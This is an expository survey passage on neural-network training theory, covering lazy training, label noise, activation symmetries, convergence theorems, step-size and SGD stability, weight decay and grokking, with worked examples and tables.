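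For regression, *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that deep ReLU networks reach the best error rate possible in the classical kernel setting. The width needs to grow only polynomially with depth, sample size and input dimension, and the proof does not need the usual assumptions about the kernel matrix. Lazy networks can therefore match kernel methods, but they are also limited to what kernel methods can achieve.

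For some targets, networks whose weights move far from initialisation have guarantees that require fewer samples. In the XOR problem, the label depends on whether two of d binary coordinates agree. The guarantees for lazy training, in which the weights stay near initialisation, require on the order of d² samples. Taheri and colleagues prove that a network with activation t² and constant width needs only about d samples, up to logarithmic factors, if its weights move far enough to pick out the relevant coordinates.

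### Lazy networks in experiments

Chizat and colleagues trained a network of 50 ReLU neurons on 1,000 samples from a three-neuron target with 100 input coordinates. The test error rose with the scale of the starting weights and levelled off at the error of the linearised network. Stopping training when the test error was lowest did not remove the difference between small and large starting weights. The neurons turned towards the target's neurons when the starting weights were small, but hardly moved when they were large.

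On CIFAR10, they compared ordinary training of two widened image classifiers with training in the lazy regime:

| Network | Training accuracy, ordinary | Test accuracy, ordinary | Training accuracy, lazy | Test accuracy, lazy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 99.9% | 89.7% | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet | 99.4% | 91.0% | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The lazy networks also did worse than a linear method with fixed random features, which reached 84.2% on the test images. But their training accuracy was low, meaning they were still far from fitting the data, so the experiment does not measure how well the nearest solution generalises. Chizat and colleagues attribute the poor fit to very unequal eigenvalues of the kernel.

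### Choosing between small and large weights

One can tell which regime a ReLU network is in by measuring the share of its neurons that are active on the same inputs before and after training. A share close to 100% indicates lazy training. For smooth activations, one can instead compare the Jacobian at the start and end of training.

As a lazy network gets wider, its tangent kernel approaches a limit that is the same for every random draw of the initial weights. If the network's initial output is also zero, different draws lead to nearly the same trained function, whether or not that function is correct. If the initial output isn't zero, some of the random initial function remains after training.

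| | Small starting weights | Large starting weights, wide network |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A delay near the origin, often further plateaus, and sometimes a slow final approach | Exponential, at a rate set by the kernel's smallest eigenvalue, which may be tiny |
| Certainty of fitting the data | No general guarantee; training can stop above zero loss | Guaranteed if the Jacobian keeps full rank, with a lower bound on its singular values, throughout a large enough ball around the start |
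| Sensitivity of the learned function to the start | Depends on the neurons' initial imbalance ratio, unless all reachable minima are perfect | High if the initial output is large; low if it is zero and the network is very wide |
| Exact recovery with fewer samples than parameters | Possible, if the flow reaches a separated branch | Not to be expected, because the nearest solution is generally imperfect |

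Small initial weights are the better choice if the target probably has few neurons and the training loss reaches zero. If the loss stalls above zero, larger initial weights with cancelling pairs of neurons make the network more likely to fit the training data, but the test error then depends on how well the labels match the kernel.

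## Noisy labels, other activations and deeper networks

The recovery results assume exact labels, a target that the network can represent, a suitable analytic activation and a single hidden layer. Practical training rarely meets all four assumptions.

### What label noise does to the zero-loss set

Suppose the labels are yᵢ = f*(xᵢ) + ξᵢ, where the ξᵢ are small random errors and ε is the length of the vector ξ. A setting that reproduces the target now has loss ε², so no zero-loss setting reproduces it exactly.

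Cooper proved that for almost all labels, the zero-loss set is a smooth surface of dimension M − n, where M is the number of parameters. This holds if the Jacobian J has rank n at every parameter setting that fits the labels, because each of the n equations then removes exactly one dimension. By Sard's theorem, a standard result on smooth functions, the labels for which this rank condition fails have measure zero. Noise from a continuous distribution therefore produces such a surface with probability one, for any architecture with a smooth activation. For a network with b outputs, the dimension is M − bn.

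The surface can also be empty, but Cooper showed that it is nonempty if the last hidden layer has at least n neurons and the activation is a smoothed version of ReLU. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) adds that far fewer neurons are probably enough.

Noiseless labels from a narrower network are among the exceptions to Cooper's theorem, so the zero-error set can have branches of different dimensions that meet. Label noise replaces these branches with a single smooth surface. The loss is Morse–Bott everywhere on this surface, though the curvature of the loss can be tiny.

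### Noise near the merged branch

In the curved directions, the earlier estimate applies, so the parameters move at most about ε/s to cancel the noise, where s is the smallest non-zero singular value of J. In a degenerate direction, a movement z typically changes the outputs by only about cz² for some constant c, so the parameters must move a distance of order √ε to cancel noise of size ε.

The triangle sample shows this on the merged branch of the six-parameter example. As before, v is the difference between the two neurons' input weights and α is the first neuron's share of the output weight. With noisy labels, the condition for zero loss becomes

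½α(1 − α)·vᵀAv ≈ Σ pᵢ ln(yᵢ/f*(xᵢ))

If the label at the origin is 1% too low, the right-hand side is about 0.01. For two neurons with equal output weights, the solutions v form an ellipse, and their lengths lie between 0.28 and 0.40. The function changes much less than the parameters, because v affects it only at second order. At the new input (0, 2), the function's error is at most about 8%.

If the same label is 1% too high, the right-hand side is negative. The left-hand side cannot be negative while both output weights are positive, so no setting near the middle of the branch fits the labels. The neurons merge, and the flow stops at the best one-neuron fit, with a loss of about 0.0002. Whether the network fits the noise therefore depends on the sign of a single label error.

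### How an idle neuron fits the noise

An idle neuron can fit noise by moving along its branch. Near this branch, the loss curves in four directions: the three parameters of the active neuron and the output weight a₂ of the idle one. With four well-placed samples, small changes in these directions fit any small noise, whatever the idle neuron's input weights w₂. With five or more samples, these changes usually leave some of the noise unfitted.

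The flow then slowly changes w₂ according to

dw₂/dt = −2a₂ Σ rᵢe^(w₂·xᵢ)xᵢ

Both a₂ and the remaining errors rᵢ are of order ε, so w₂ drifts at a speed of order ε². The drift lowers the remaining loss by making the values of e^(w₂·x) on the samples resemble the leftover noise. It can end at an exact fit if the network has at least as many parameters as samples.

The square sample with a fifth point at the origin is a good test because it has no imperfect minima when the labels are exact. Suppose the target is 2e^(x₁) and the label at the origin is 1.98 instead of 2. The table shows, to leading order in the noise, a flow that starts beside the idle-neuron branch with w₂ = (2, 0.1).

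| | Settled beside the branch | Noise fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Time | about 100 | about 4,000 |
| Idle neuron's input weights | (2, 0.1) | (1.7, 0.7) |
| Idle neuron's output weight | 0.013 | 0.074 |
| Error at (1, 1) | 0.1% | 5% |
| Error at (2, 2) | 3% | 47% |

A 1% error in one label thus becomes a 47% error at an input outside the sample, and most of that error develops long after the network has come close to the target. Stopping training early avoids most of it, and large training steps can also give some protection. If the label error is ten times smaller, the idle neuron drifts to the same place but takes a hundred times as long, and the final errors are about ten times smaller.

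### Surplus neurons and repeated noise

Extra neurons increase the error from noisy labels in some settings but not in others. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019) analyses training on an unlimited stream of fresh noisy samples. For sigmoidal networks, the final error grows in proportion to the noise variance, the learning rate and the number of surplus neurons. According to *Neural networks* (2023), the effect of surplus neurons depends on whether the output weights are trained. If the output weights are fixed, one trained neuron matches each target neuron and the rest only add noise. If they are trained, several neurons can match the same target neuron, and their average is more accurate than any one of them.

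Neither result applies directly to gradient flow on a fixed sample. With fresh samples, the error shrinks to zero along with the learning rate because the noise averages out. A fixed sample has the same label errors throughout training, so smaller steps only make the network follow the drift more closely.

With enough samples per parameter, the starting point can stop affecting the result, although the noise still causes an error. For models whose output depends on one weighted sum of normally distributed inputs, Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, give conditions under which all local minima have the same asymptotic properties, such as their distance from the target, once the ratio of samples to parameters exceeds a constant. Earlier general results needed on the order of d log d samples for d parameters. In experiments with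 200 parameters, they ran gradient descent from 30 random starts on each data set. The runs reached the same minimum above a threshold ratio but ended far apart below it.

### Targets that the network cannot represent

If no parameter setting reproduces the target, the natural goal is the network's best approximation to it. The labels then equal this best network's outputs plus a misfit, which affects gradient flow exactly as noise would. For instance, the five labels in the last example could be exact measurements of a function that dips by 1% near the origin. The flow would end at the same parameters, because it depends only on the labels.

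A misfit, by contrast, does not average out. As the sample grows, one can hope for an error close to the best approximation error, but not for zero. Makridakis (2026), in *Variational Principles and Machine Learning*, derives results of this kind by treating the training loss as an approximation to a loss over all inputs. The network must be able to approximate the target, and the training loss must be stable, meaning roughly that it cannot stay small for functions far from the target as the number of samples increases. The limits of global minimisers then have an error bounded in terms of the network's best approximation error.

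When training finds only an approximate local minimiser, Makridakis shows that the computed loss bounds the error if the loss is stable. Without stability, a local minimiser can have a small training loss and still be far from the target. The results cover minimisers but not the path of training. They also do not replace the recovery theorems for small samples, because a growing sample eventually outnumbers the parameters of a network of fixed size.

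### Why tanh, sigmoid and softplus need an adjustment

The list of branches relies on neurons with different input weights being linearly independent. Three common activations break this rule because of a symmetry:

| Activation | Symmetry | Neurons that can cancel |
|---|---|---|
| tanh | σ(t) + σ(−t) = 0 | Two, with input weights w and −w |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−t)) | σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1 | Four, with input weights ±w and ±v |
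| Softplus, ln(1 + eᵗ) | σ(t) − σ(−t) = t | Four, with input weights ±w and ±2w |

The symmetries create perfect minima that are missing from the list. In a sigmoid network, for example, four surplus neurons with input weights w, −w, v and −v and output weights c, c, −c and −c cancel for any c, w and v. With d input coordinates, this family has dimension 2d + 1, which is smaller than the 4d for four idle neurons.

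One remedy is to count symmetric neurons as copies, as Zhang and colleagues do for tanh. A tanh neuron with zero input weights needs separate treatment, because it outputs zero whatever its output weight is.

The other remedy is the sideways shift of Luo and colleagues, from σ(t) to σ(t + h). For tanh,

tanh(w·x + h) + tanh(−w·x + h) ≈ 2h/cosh²(w·x)

when h is small. The two neurons no longer cancel exactly, but at h = 0.01 their sum is never more than about 0.02. The exact theorems then apply, yet some singular values of the Jacobian are only of order h, so wrong solutions may be very close. The shift must also stay fixed during training. If each neuron has its own trainable constant, reversing the constant's sign along with the weights restores the symmetry.

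### What changes with ReLU

ReLU has a rescaling symmetry, because multiplying a neuron's input weights by a positive number c and dividing its output weight by c leaves the neuron's function unchanged. Every active neuron therefore adds a flat direction to the set of perfect minima, and neurons whose input weights are positive multiples of each other count as copies.

Gradient flow is constrained along these directions. Since tσ′(t) = σ(t) for ReLU, a² and |w|² change at the same rate, so a² − |w|² stays constant for each neuron. Under the starting condition of Boursier and Flammarion's theorem on small weights, this means a could reach zero only at the same time as w, so the output weights cannot change sign.

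The kink at zero causes a more serious problem because a ReLU network can be exactly right on a whole region and wrong outside it, whereas a wrong analytic function has an error at almost any new sample. If each neuron has a trainable bias, a surplus neuron can be switched off on every sample and still be active elsewhere. The loss is then zero whatever that neuron's output weight, and its gradient is zero.

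Imperfect minima of this sort lie arbitrarily close to a substantial part of the idle-neuron branch, however many samples there are. They can change predictions only outside the convex hull of the samples (the smallest convex region containing the samples), because a neuron that is off at all the samples is also off everywhere in the hull.

Smoothing the ReLU's kink does not fully solve the problem. Cooper's example of a smoothed ReLU is zero for t ≤ 0 and t·e^(−1/t) for t > 0. It has derivatives of every order, so the dimension theorem covers it, but it is not analytic at zero, and a unit using it can still output zero on the whole sample.

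### Sample counts for deeper networks

For deeper networks, Zhang and colleagues bound the optimistic sample size by embedding a narrow network in a wide one. The basic step splits a neuron into two copies. Both keep the original incoming weights, and they divide each outgoing weight in the proportions α and 1 − α, so the network's function does not change.

As with two layers, the copies add no independent derivative functions, so the model rank is at most the number of parameters in the narrow network. Repeating the step extends this bound to any larger width. So if a narrower network with the same number of layers can express the target, the optimistic sample size is at most that network's parameter count.

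For a network with L layers of weights, d inputs, hidden widths m₁, …, m_(L−1), one output and no constants, the number of parameters is

dm₁ + m₁m₂ + … + m_(L−2)m_(L−1) + m_(L−1)

The bound is the same expression with the narrow network's widths. For a target with one neuron in every hidden layer, the bound is d + L − 1.

A network with ten inputs and three hidden layers of 100 neurons has 21,100 parameters. If a network with hidden widths 5, 5 and 5 expresses the target, the bound is 50 + 25 + 25 + 5 = 105 samples. Widening the large network does not raise this bound. Zhang and colleagues expect the same argument to work for convolutional and residual networks, but prove it only for fully connected ones. The true value may be lower than 105, because nobody has an exact count of the independent derivatives in deeper networks.

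Their experiments, mentioned earlier, used only two-layer tanh networks and a target with five inputs and three neurons. The three architectures, made 100 times as wide as the target needs, were:

| Architecture | Parameters | Optimistic sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 700 | 7 |
| Local connections without shared weights | 1,500 | 15 |
| Fully connected | 2,100 | 21 |

The networks recovered the target from far fewer samples than parameters, which supports the estimate for two layers but leaves deeper networks untested.

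As with two layers, this linear guarantee is much weaker than recovery stability, and Zhao and colleagues rank the two in the same order.

The dimension count behind Luo and colleagues' separation result does not depend on the number of layers, however. Applied to a deep analytic network, it gives a stability threshold that neither group states. Let the surplus neurons in each layer have zero outgoing weights to the neurons that compute the target, and leave their other weights free. This is a flat family of perfect minima. If primes mark the narrow network's widths and M′ is its parameter count, the family's codimension is

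M′ + (m₁ − m₁′)m₂′ + … + (m_(L−2) − m′_(L−2))m′_(L−1) + (m_(L−1) − m′_(L−1))

With at least this many samples in almost any positions, almost every point of the family is recovery stable. For two layers the formula reduces to m + m₀d, the threshold found earlier. For the example with three hidden layers it gives:

| Hidden widths | Parameters | Linear guarantee from at most | Recovery stability from at most |
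|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 21,100 | 105 samples | 1,150 samples |
| 200, 200, 200 | 82,200 | 105 samples | 2,250 samples |

The stability threshold grows in proportion to the width, while the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width. As in the two-layer case, the result applies only to a flow that has already come close to the family.

### Convergence theorems for general architectures

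Two recent papers are about whether training converges in a broad range of networks. Jakhmola (2025), in *Gradient Flow Convergence Guarantee for General Neural Network Architectures*, considers polynomial layers combined with activations made of polynomial pieces, such as leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs. If the number of parameters is at least the number of samples times the number of outputs, and the inputs and starting weights come from continuous distributions, the theorem bounds the errors by e^(−λ₀t) times their initial size up to any chosen time T.

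The rate λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue reached by the tangent kernel JJᵀ between times 0 and T. It can shrink towards zero as T grows, so the theorem does not establish a fixed exponential rate or even convergence to zero loss. On a finite interval, any steadily falling loss, even one that levels off above zero, lies below some slowly decaying exponential.

The activation t³ meets the theorem's conditions, but in a two-layer network with two input coordinates and no bias terms, J has rank at most 4 at any width. Such a network cannot fit five random labels, so the proof's claim that the kernel is almost always non-singular is wrong in this case.

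Jakhmola's extension to ReLU also has a gap, because it compares two kernel matrices entry by entry, which does not show that one gives a faster decay than the other. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix of ones is at least as large as the identity in every entry, but it has an eigenvalue of zero. Wide ReLU networks stop at a positive loss on Boursier and Flammarion's three-point data set, which directly contradicts the extension's conclusion.

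Jakhmola trained networks to fit random labels on 1,000 samples, using a very small learning rate. The fully connected networks had 50 outputs and between about 30,000 and 200,000 parameters, some below the required 50,000 and some above it. Their training curves came closer to exponential decay as the networks grew. Because the labels were random, the experiments give no evidence about generalisation.

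Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, proves a more careful result for gradient descent with ordinary step sizes, covering many networks built from analytic blocks, including transformers that normalise the input to each block. For almost all starting weights, and after an arbitrarily small rescaling of the layers, training reaches a region where the gradient is below a chosen tolerance. The step size must respect a bound on the local curvature and avoid finitely many exceptional values.

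In Wang's theorem, the loss falls at each step by a factor that depends on the current smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel. This eigenvalue stays positive before training reaches the region, but it can shrink, so the theorem allows both exponential and slower convergence. Where J has rank n, the gradient 2Jᵀr is zero only if all the errors r are zero, so every stationary point there is a global minimum. But training can approach a point where the rank drops, and Wang does not rule out a positive loss there, so a small gradient does not guarantee a small loss.

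Neither theorem bounds the test error, and neither could do so without further assumptions, because both allow arbitrary labels.

Greater width makes convergence easier to prove but can hinder exact recovery. Wang's main sufficient condition requires one block to have more hidden neurons than the number of samples times the number of outputs. In a two-layer network with one output, this means m > n, but no branch of perfect minima has a stability guarantee unless n ≥ m + m₀d.

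## Finite steps, mini-batches and weight decay

In practice, training takes finite steps, usually computes each step from a few samples, and often shrinks the weights along the way. Small enough steps follow gradient flow closely. Wu, Wang and Fazel (2025), in *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, add that momentum has a continuous-time counterpart, but that the continuous-time limit of the adaptive method Adam is unclear. They also note that efficient runs use steps too large for the small-step theory, and such steps restrict where training can end.

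### The sharpest minimum a step size allows

Gradient descent with step size η replaces θ with θ − η∇R(θ). On the parabola R = 5y², which has curvature 10, each step multiplies y by 1 − 10η. If η = 0.05, the factor is 0.5 and y halves each time. If η = 0.15, the factor is −0.5, so y overshoots the minimum but still gets closer. If η = 0.21, the factor is −1.1, so |y| grows from 0.01 to more than 1 in 50 steps.

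For curvature λ the factor is 1 − ηλ, which lies between −1 and 1 only if 0 < λ < 2/η. Near a zero-loss setting of the weights, the same calculation applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian, and in flat directions the factor is 1. Gradient descent can therefore settle only where the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, the *sharpness*, is at most 2/η. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) states this as a theorem for smooth sets of minima.

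Gradient flow has no such filter. Chemnitz and colleagues illustrate the difference with the loss (1 − θ₁θ₂)² and a start at (2.5, 0.41). The flow hardly moves and ends at about (2.50, 0.40), where the sharpness is 12.8. Gradient descent with η = ¼ cannot stay there, because its limit is 8. It oscillates with growing swings, and within 20 steps it is close to (−1, −1), where the sharpness is 4. (The printed step size, ½, would leave no minimum strictly below the limit.)

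The limit on η also determines how many steps a slow approach takes. For the square sample and the target 2e^(x₁), the sharpness at idle weights (2, 0) is about 190, so η must stay below about 0.011. Reducing the distance tenfold then takes at least 2,500 steps, compared with more than seven million at idle weights (2, 0.99).

Wu, Ma and E (2018) compared the limit with the sharpness of trained networks in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*. They used 1,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and 1,000 from two classes of CIFAR10, and trained to a loss below 10⁻⁴.

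| Step size η | Limit 2/η | Sharpness, FashionMNIST | Sharpness, CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | diverged |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | diverged |

Most runs ended with the sharpness just below the limit of 2/η, although flatter minima existed. In typical runs the sharpness rises during training until it reaches 2/η, then hovers there for a while as the loss goes up and down. This regime is called the *edge of stability*. When a network trains in this regime, the result depends on the step size, and gradient flow from the same initialisation may well reach a different minimum.

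### Two meanings of "stable"

Recovery stability means that gradient flow returns to the same function after a small disturbance. It neither implies nor follows from step-size stability, which means that a discrete algorithm can settle at a point.

With the triangle sample and the target 2e^(x₁), every zero-loss setting is perfect, so the whole merged branch is recovery stable. The sharpness is about 61 where the output weights are 1 and 1, and about 550 where they are 5 and −3. Gradient descent with η = 0.01 has a sharpness limit of 2/η = 200, so it can settle at the first setting but not the second. This does not harm generalisation, because both settings give the target.

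A finite step size can also prevent gradient descent from settling at the target. In the one-neuron example with a single sample, the sharpness along the curve of minima a = e^(−w) is 2(1 + e^(2w)). It is 16.8 at w = 1, where the network matches the target, and 4 at w = 0, where the network wrongly outputs 1 everywhere. With η = 0.2, the sharpness limit 2/η is 10, so gradient descent can settle at the constant function but not at the target.

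### Mini-batches

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a random subset of the samples, called a mini-batch. At zero loss, every sample's error is zero, so every mini-batch has zero gradient and SGD stops there too. But curvature differs between mini-batches, so a minimum that is stable under the average curvature may be unstable under the curvature of some mini-batches.

Chemnitz and colleagues define stability for SGD on a smooth set of minima. A minimum θ* is stable if, for every neighbourhood V of θ* within the set, there is a positive volume of starting points from which SGD has a positive probability of converging to a minimum in V. The definition allows nearby endpoints because a run will almost never converge to a point chosen in advance on a continuous set.

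Their criterion follows a small displacement off the set. A mini-batch with Hessian H multiplies it by the matrix A = I − ηH. The *Lyapunov exponent* is the average growth rate over many steps:

Λ = lim (1/t)·ln‖Aₜ···A₁‖

A typical minimum is stable if Λ is negative and unstable if Λ is positive. (The printed conditions also require I − A to be invertible on the directions off the set. No mini-batch smaller than the full sample can meet this, so it must be a slip.)

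For example, with one direction, η = 1 and two equally likely mini-batches of curvature 0.5 and 2.5, each step multiplies the displacement by 0.5 or −1.5. In a typical run, the size of the displacement shrinks to 0.75 times its value every two steps, so Λ is about −0.14 and the displacement shrinks to zero. But its mean square grows by a factor of 1.25 per step, because rare runs draw the second mini-batch many times.

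Studies that require the mean square to stay bounded therefore use a stricter test than the Lyapunov exponent. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) notes that experiments can measure the exponent directly. Under the mean-square test, *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) proves that the largest stable step size never falls as the batch grows, so a smaller batch never makes a minimum more stable. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) derives a limit of 2/η on the sum of all the curvatures, whereas full-batch training limits only the largest curvature. The limit on the sum must weaken as the batch approaches the full sample.

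Wu, Ma and E tested a mean-square condition that limits the *non-uniformity*, the spread of curvature between samples, to about √B/η for a small batch of size B. They first ran full-batch gradient descent with η = 0.1 on FashionMNIST images, including 200 with random labels, and reached a minimum with non-uniformity 51.7. The limit is 10 for B = 1, 20 for B = 4 and 100 for B = 100. When they switched to SGD, it left the minimum with the two smaller batches and stayed with the largest, as predicted. On clean labels, the switch raised test accuracy only slightly, from 80.04% to 80.73% with B = 1 and to 80.40% with B = 4.

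### When large steps limit overfitting

The clearest guarantee is for networks with one input coordinate. In *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied two-layer ReLU networks of any width with trainable biases, using half the mean squared error as the loss. Such a network computes a piecewise linear function, and the total change of slope at the kinks measures the function's roughness. Qiao and colleagues proved that where the sharpness is at most 2/η, a weighted version of this total is at most 1/η − ½ plus a term that depends on the label noise.

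A kink in the middle of the data carries a large weight because many samples lie on each side of it. Changing the neuron that makes the kink changes the output at all the samples on the neuron's active side, which makes the loss sharp. A neuron with a kink near the edge of the data can act on very few samples. For inputs spread evenly over [−1, 1], a kink at 0.9 has about 1/800 the weight of an equal kink at 0.

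Fitting noisy labels exactly requires a very rough function. For evenly spaced inputs and pure-noise labels, the sharpness of any exact fit grows at least as fast as order n², so gradient descent cannot settle on one unless the step size η is of order 1/n² or smaller. This changes the earlier conclusion about label noise, because gradient flow may reach an exact fit where gradient descent with a practical step size cannot settle.

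Qiao and colleagues derive two rates for the interior of the data, up to logarithmic factors. If labels and outputs are bounded, the gap between training and test error is at most of order n^(−2/5). If the label noise is Gaussian and the target has limited roughness, the mean squared error relative to the target is of order n^(−4/5), the best possible rate for such targets and one that lazy networks cannot achieve. The second result also assumes bounded weights and a training loss no higher than the target's. Gradient descent met the loss condition in the experiments, but no theorem guarantees that it will.

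With more input coordinates, the protection depends on where the inputs lie. On a sphere, a plane can separate any point from the others, so a ReLU neuron can fit that point alone. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, construct a network with at most n neurons that fits any n labels on the sphere with sharpness at most 1 + (D² + 2)/n, where D bounds the size of the labels. For 1,000 random labels of 1 or −1, the sharpness is at most 1.003, so a perfect fit is stable at almost any step size below 2.

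Inputs with low-dimensional structure are harder to separate in this way. If they are spread uniformly over a few m-dimensional balls, Liang and colleagues bound the gap between training and test error by order n^(−1/(2m+4)), an exponent that does not depend on the number of input coordinates. Even for lines (m = 1), halving the bound takes 64 times as many samples. The guarantees get worse for distributions that concentrate near a sphere, and lower bounds show that part of this deterioration is real.

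Their experiments show a much larger contrast than these rates suggest. They trained ReLU networks in 50 dimensions on labels with noise of variance 1 and measured the squared error relative to the noiseless target at the training inputs. The error was 1.02 for inputs on a sphere, so the network had fitted essentially all the noise, but only 0.07 for inputs on 20 lines.

Flatness is also a weaker guarantee of generalisation under the logistic loss, the standard loss for two-class problems. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, construct networks that fit any labels with outputs γ or −γ and have sharpness of order (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ). The logistic loss flattens as the network fits the labels more confidently, so increasing γ can make a solution as flat as desired even when the function it learns is wrong.

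The gap between training and test loss still tends to zero if the outputs are bounded and the length of the weight vector grows more slowly than n. Qiao and Wang also prove that the excess test loss over the best possible predictor is of order n^(−2/5), but only for inputs between the outermost regions where the true label probabilities are uncertain. This result assumes that the solution's excess loss already tends to zero, and improves the rate of convergence. In their experiments, gradient descent with a constant step did not end at the flat, overfitting solutions, especially with large samples.

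Wu, Wang and Fazel describe a theorem on exact recovery for two-layer networks with activation t². Given on the order of m₀d random samples from a target with m₀ neurons, a zero-loss solution with the smallest Hessian trace (the sum of all the curvatures) reproduces the target with high probability, even in an overparameterised network. But the step size only limits the curvature, so it does not ensure that training finds the flattest solution.

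### Slow selection along the zero-loss set

Weight decay adds (ρ/2)|θ|² to the loss, where ρ is a small positive number, and so pulls every weight towards zero. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that gradient flow then has two phases as ρ tends to zero. It first follows the path without weight decay to a set of minima. At times of order 1/ρ it drifts along that set according to

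dθ/ds = −Pθ, with s = ρt

Here P keeps only the part of a vector that points along the set. The drift steadily reduces the length of θ. The proof assumes that the path without weight decay stays bounded and that the loss is Morse–Bott along the whole set.

This could explain *grokking*, in which test error improves long after training error has reached zero. A lazy solution fits the data first, and weight decay then slowly replaces it. The theorem concerns only optimisation, and a smaller norm does not guarantee a better function. In the one-neuron example, the shortest weight vector on the curve a = e^(−w) has w ≈ 0.43. The learned function is about 2.35 at x = 3, while the target is 7.39.

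On the merged branch of the six-parameter example, where the output weights are a and ā − a, the squared norm is

a² + (ā − a)² + 2|w̄|²

It is smallest at a = ā/2, the middle of the branch. The pull along the line gives da/dt = −ρ(a − ā/2), so the distance from the middle shrinks like e^(−ρt). Starting from output weights 5 and −3, with ρ = 0.001, the weights come within 0.04 of equality with ā/2 after about 4,600 units of time. (The merged branch has degenerate directions, so the theorem does not cover it, but this calculation needs only the norm along the line.)

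The middle of the merged branch has squared norm ā²/2 + 2|w̄|², and the shortest point of the idle-neuron branch, where the idle weights are zero, has squared norm ā² + |w̄|². The middle is therefore shorter only if |ā| exceeds √2·|w̄|, so it is not always the shortest perfect minimum. For the target 2e^(x₁), the squared norms are 4 and 5, so the middle is shorter. Even then, a flow that has reached the idle-neuron branch typically slides to zero idle weights and stays there, because the drift finds only a local minimum of the norm.

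Gradient noise can cause a similar drift. Ordinary SGD has no noise once the network fits every label exactly, but adding fresh random noise to the labels at every step keeps the weights moving, and they then drift towards minima with a small Hessian trace. On the merged branch, the trace depends on a only through a² + (ā − a)², so this drift also leads to the middle. On the idle-neuron branch with the triangle sample, it leads to idle weights of about (0.17, 0) and weight decay leads to (0, 0), but the network computes the same function in both cases.

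Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, prove that gradient descent with finite steps and weight decay enters a neighbourhood of the zero-loss set. While it remains there, the training loss is of order η² and its gradient is of order η. The theorem assumes that the zero-loss set separates the starting point from the region around the origin, so that training cannot go around it. Only a set of codimension 1 can separate them. With two or more samples, the codimension is typically at least 2, so the assumption fails for most of the networks considered here.

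Their decomposition of the test error does not need that assumption. It divides the input space into cells, one around each training input, and bounds the error by three parts: how much each label differs from the target across its cell, how much the network's outputs differ from the training labels, and how much its output varies within a cell. In this account, grokking occurs when the error on the training labels becomes small well before the variation within cells does, and a long stay near the minima can then reduce that variation. The bound is of limited use with noisy labels, because its noise term is at least six times the noise variance per output, however large the sample.

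### Checking a real run

Halving the step size η tests whether the solution depends on taking finite steps. The second run should start from the same weights and take twice as many steps, to cover the same training time. If the two networks give nearly the same predictions on held-out inputs, the step size probably matters little. If they differ, further halving shows whether the predictions converge. The sharpness can be estimated by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian. If it is close to 2/η in the first run, the step size may have affected the solution, because halving it allows minima twice as sharp. For mini-batch training, a full-batch run from the same start shows whether the batches matter.

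One can test recovery stability by adding a small random displacement to the final weights, training again with small steps and no weight decay, and comparing the predictions before and after. The test needs several sizes of displacement, because the function may change only at second order, as in the cosh family of imperfect minima. Training should continue until the difference in predictions stops shrinking, because the weights can still be moving along degenerate directions when the loss is tiny.

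The held-out inputs should cover the whole region where the network will be used. If they all lay on the two lines where the cosh family matches the target, the test would miss errors elsewhere. Comparing two networks requires no labels, but an isolated imperfect minimum can pass both tests, so some held-out inputs also need correct labels.
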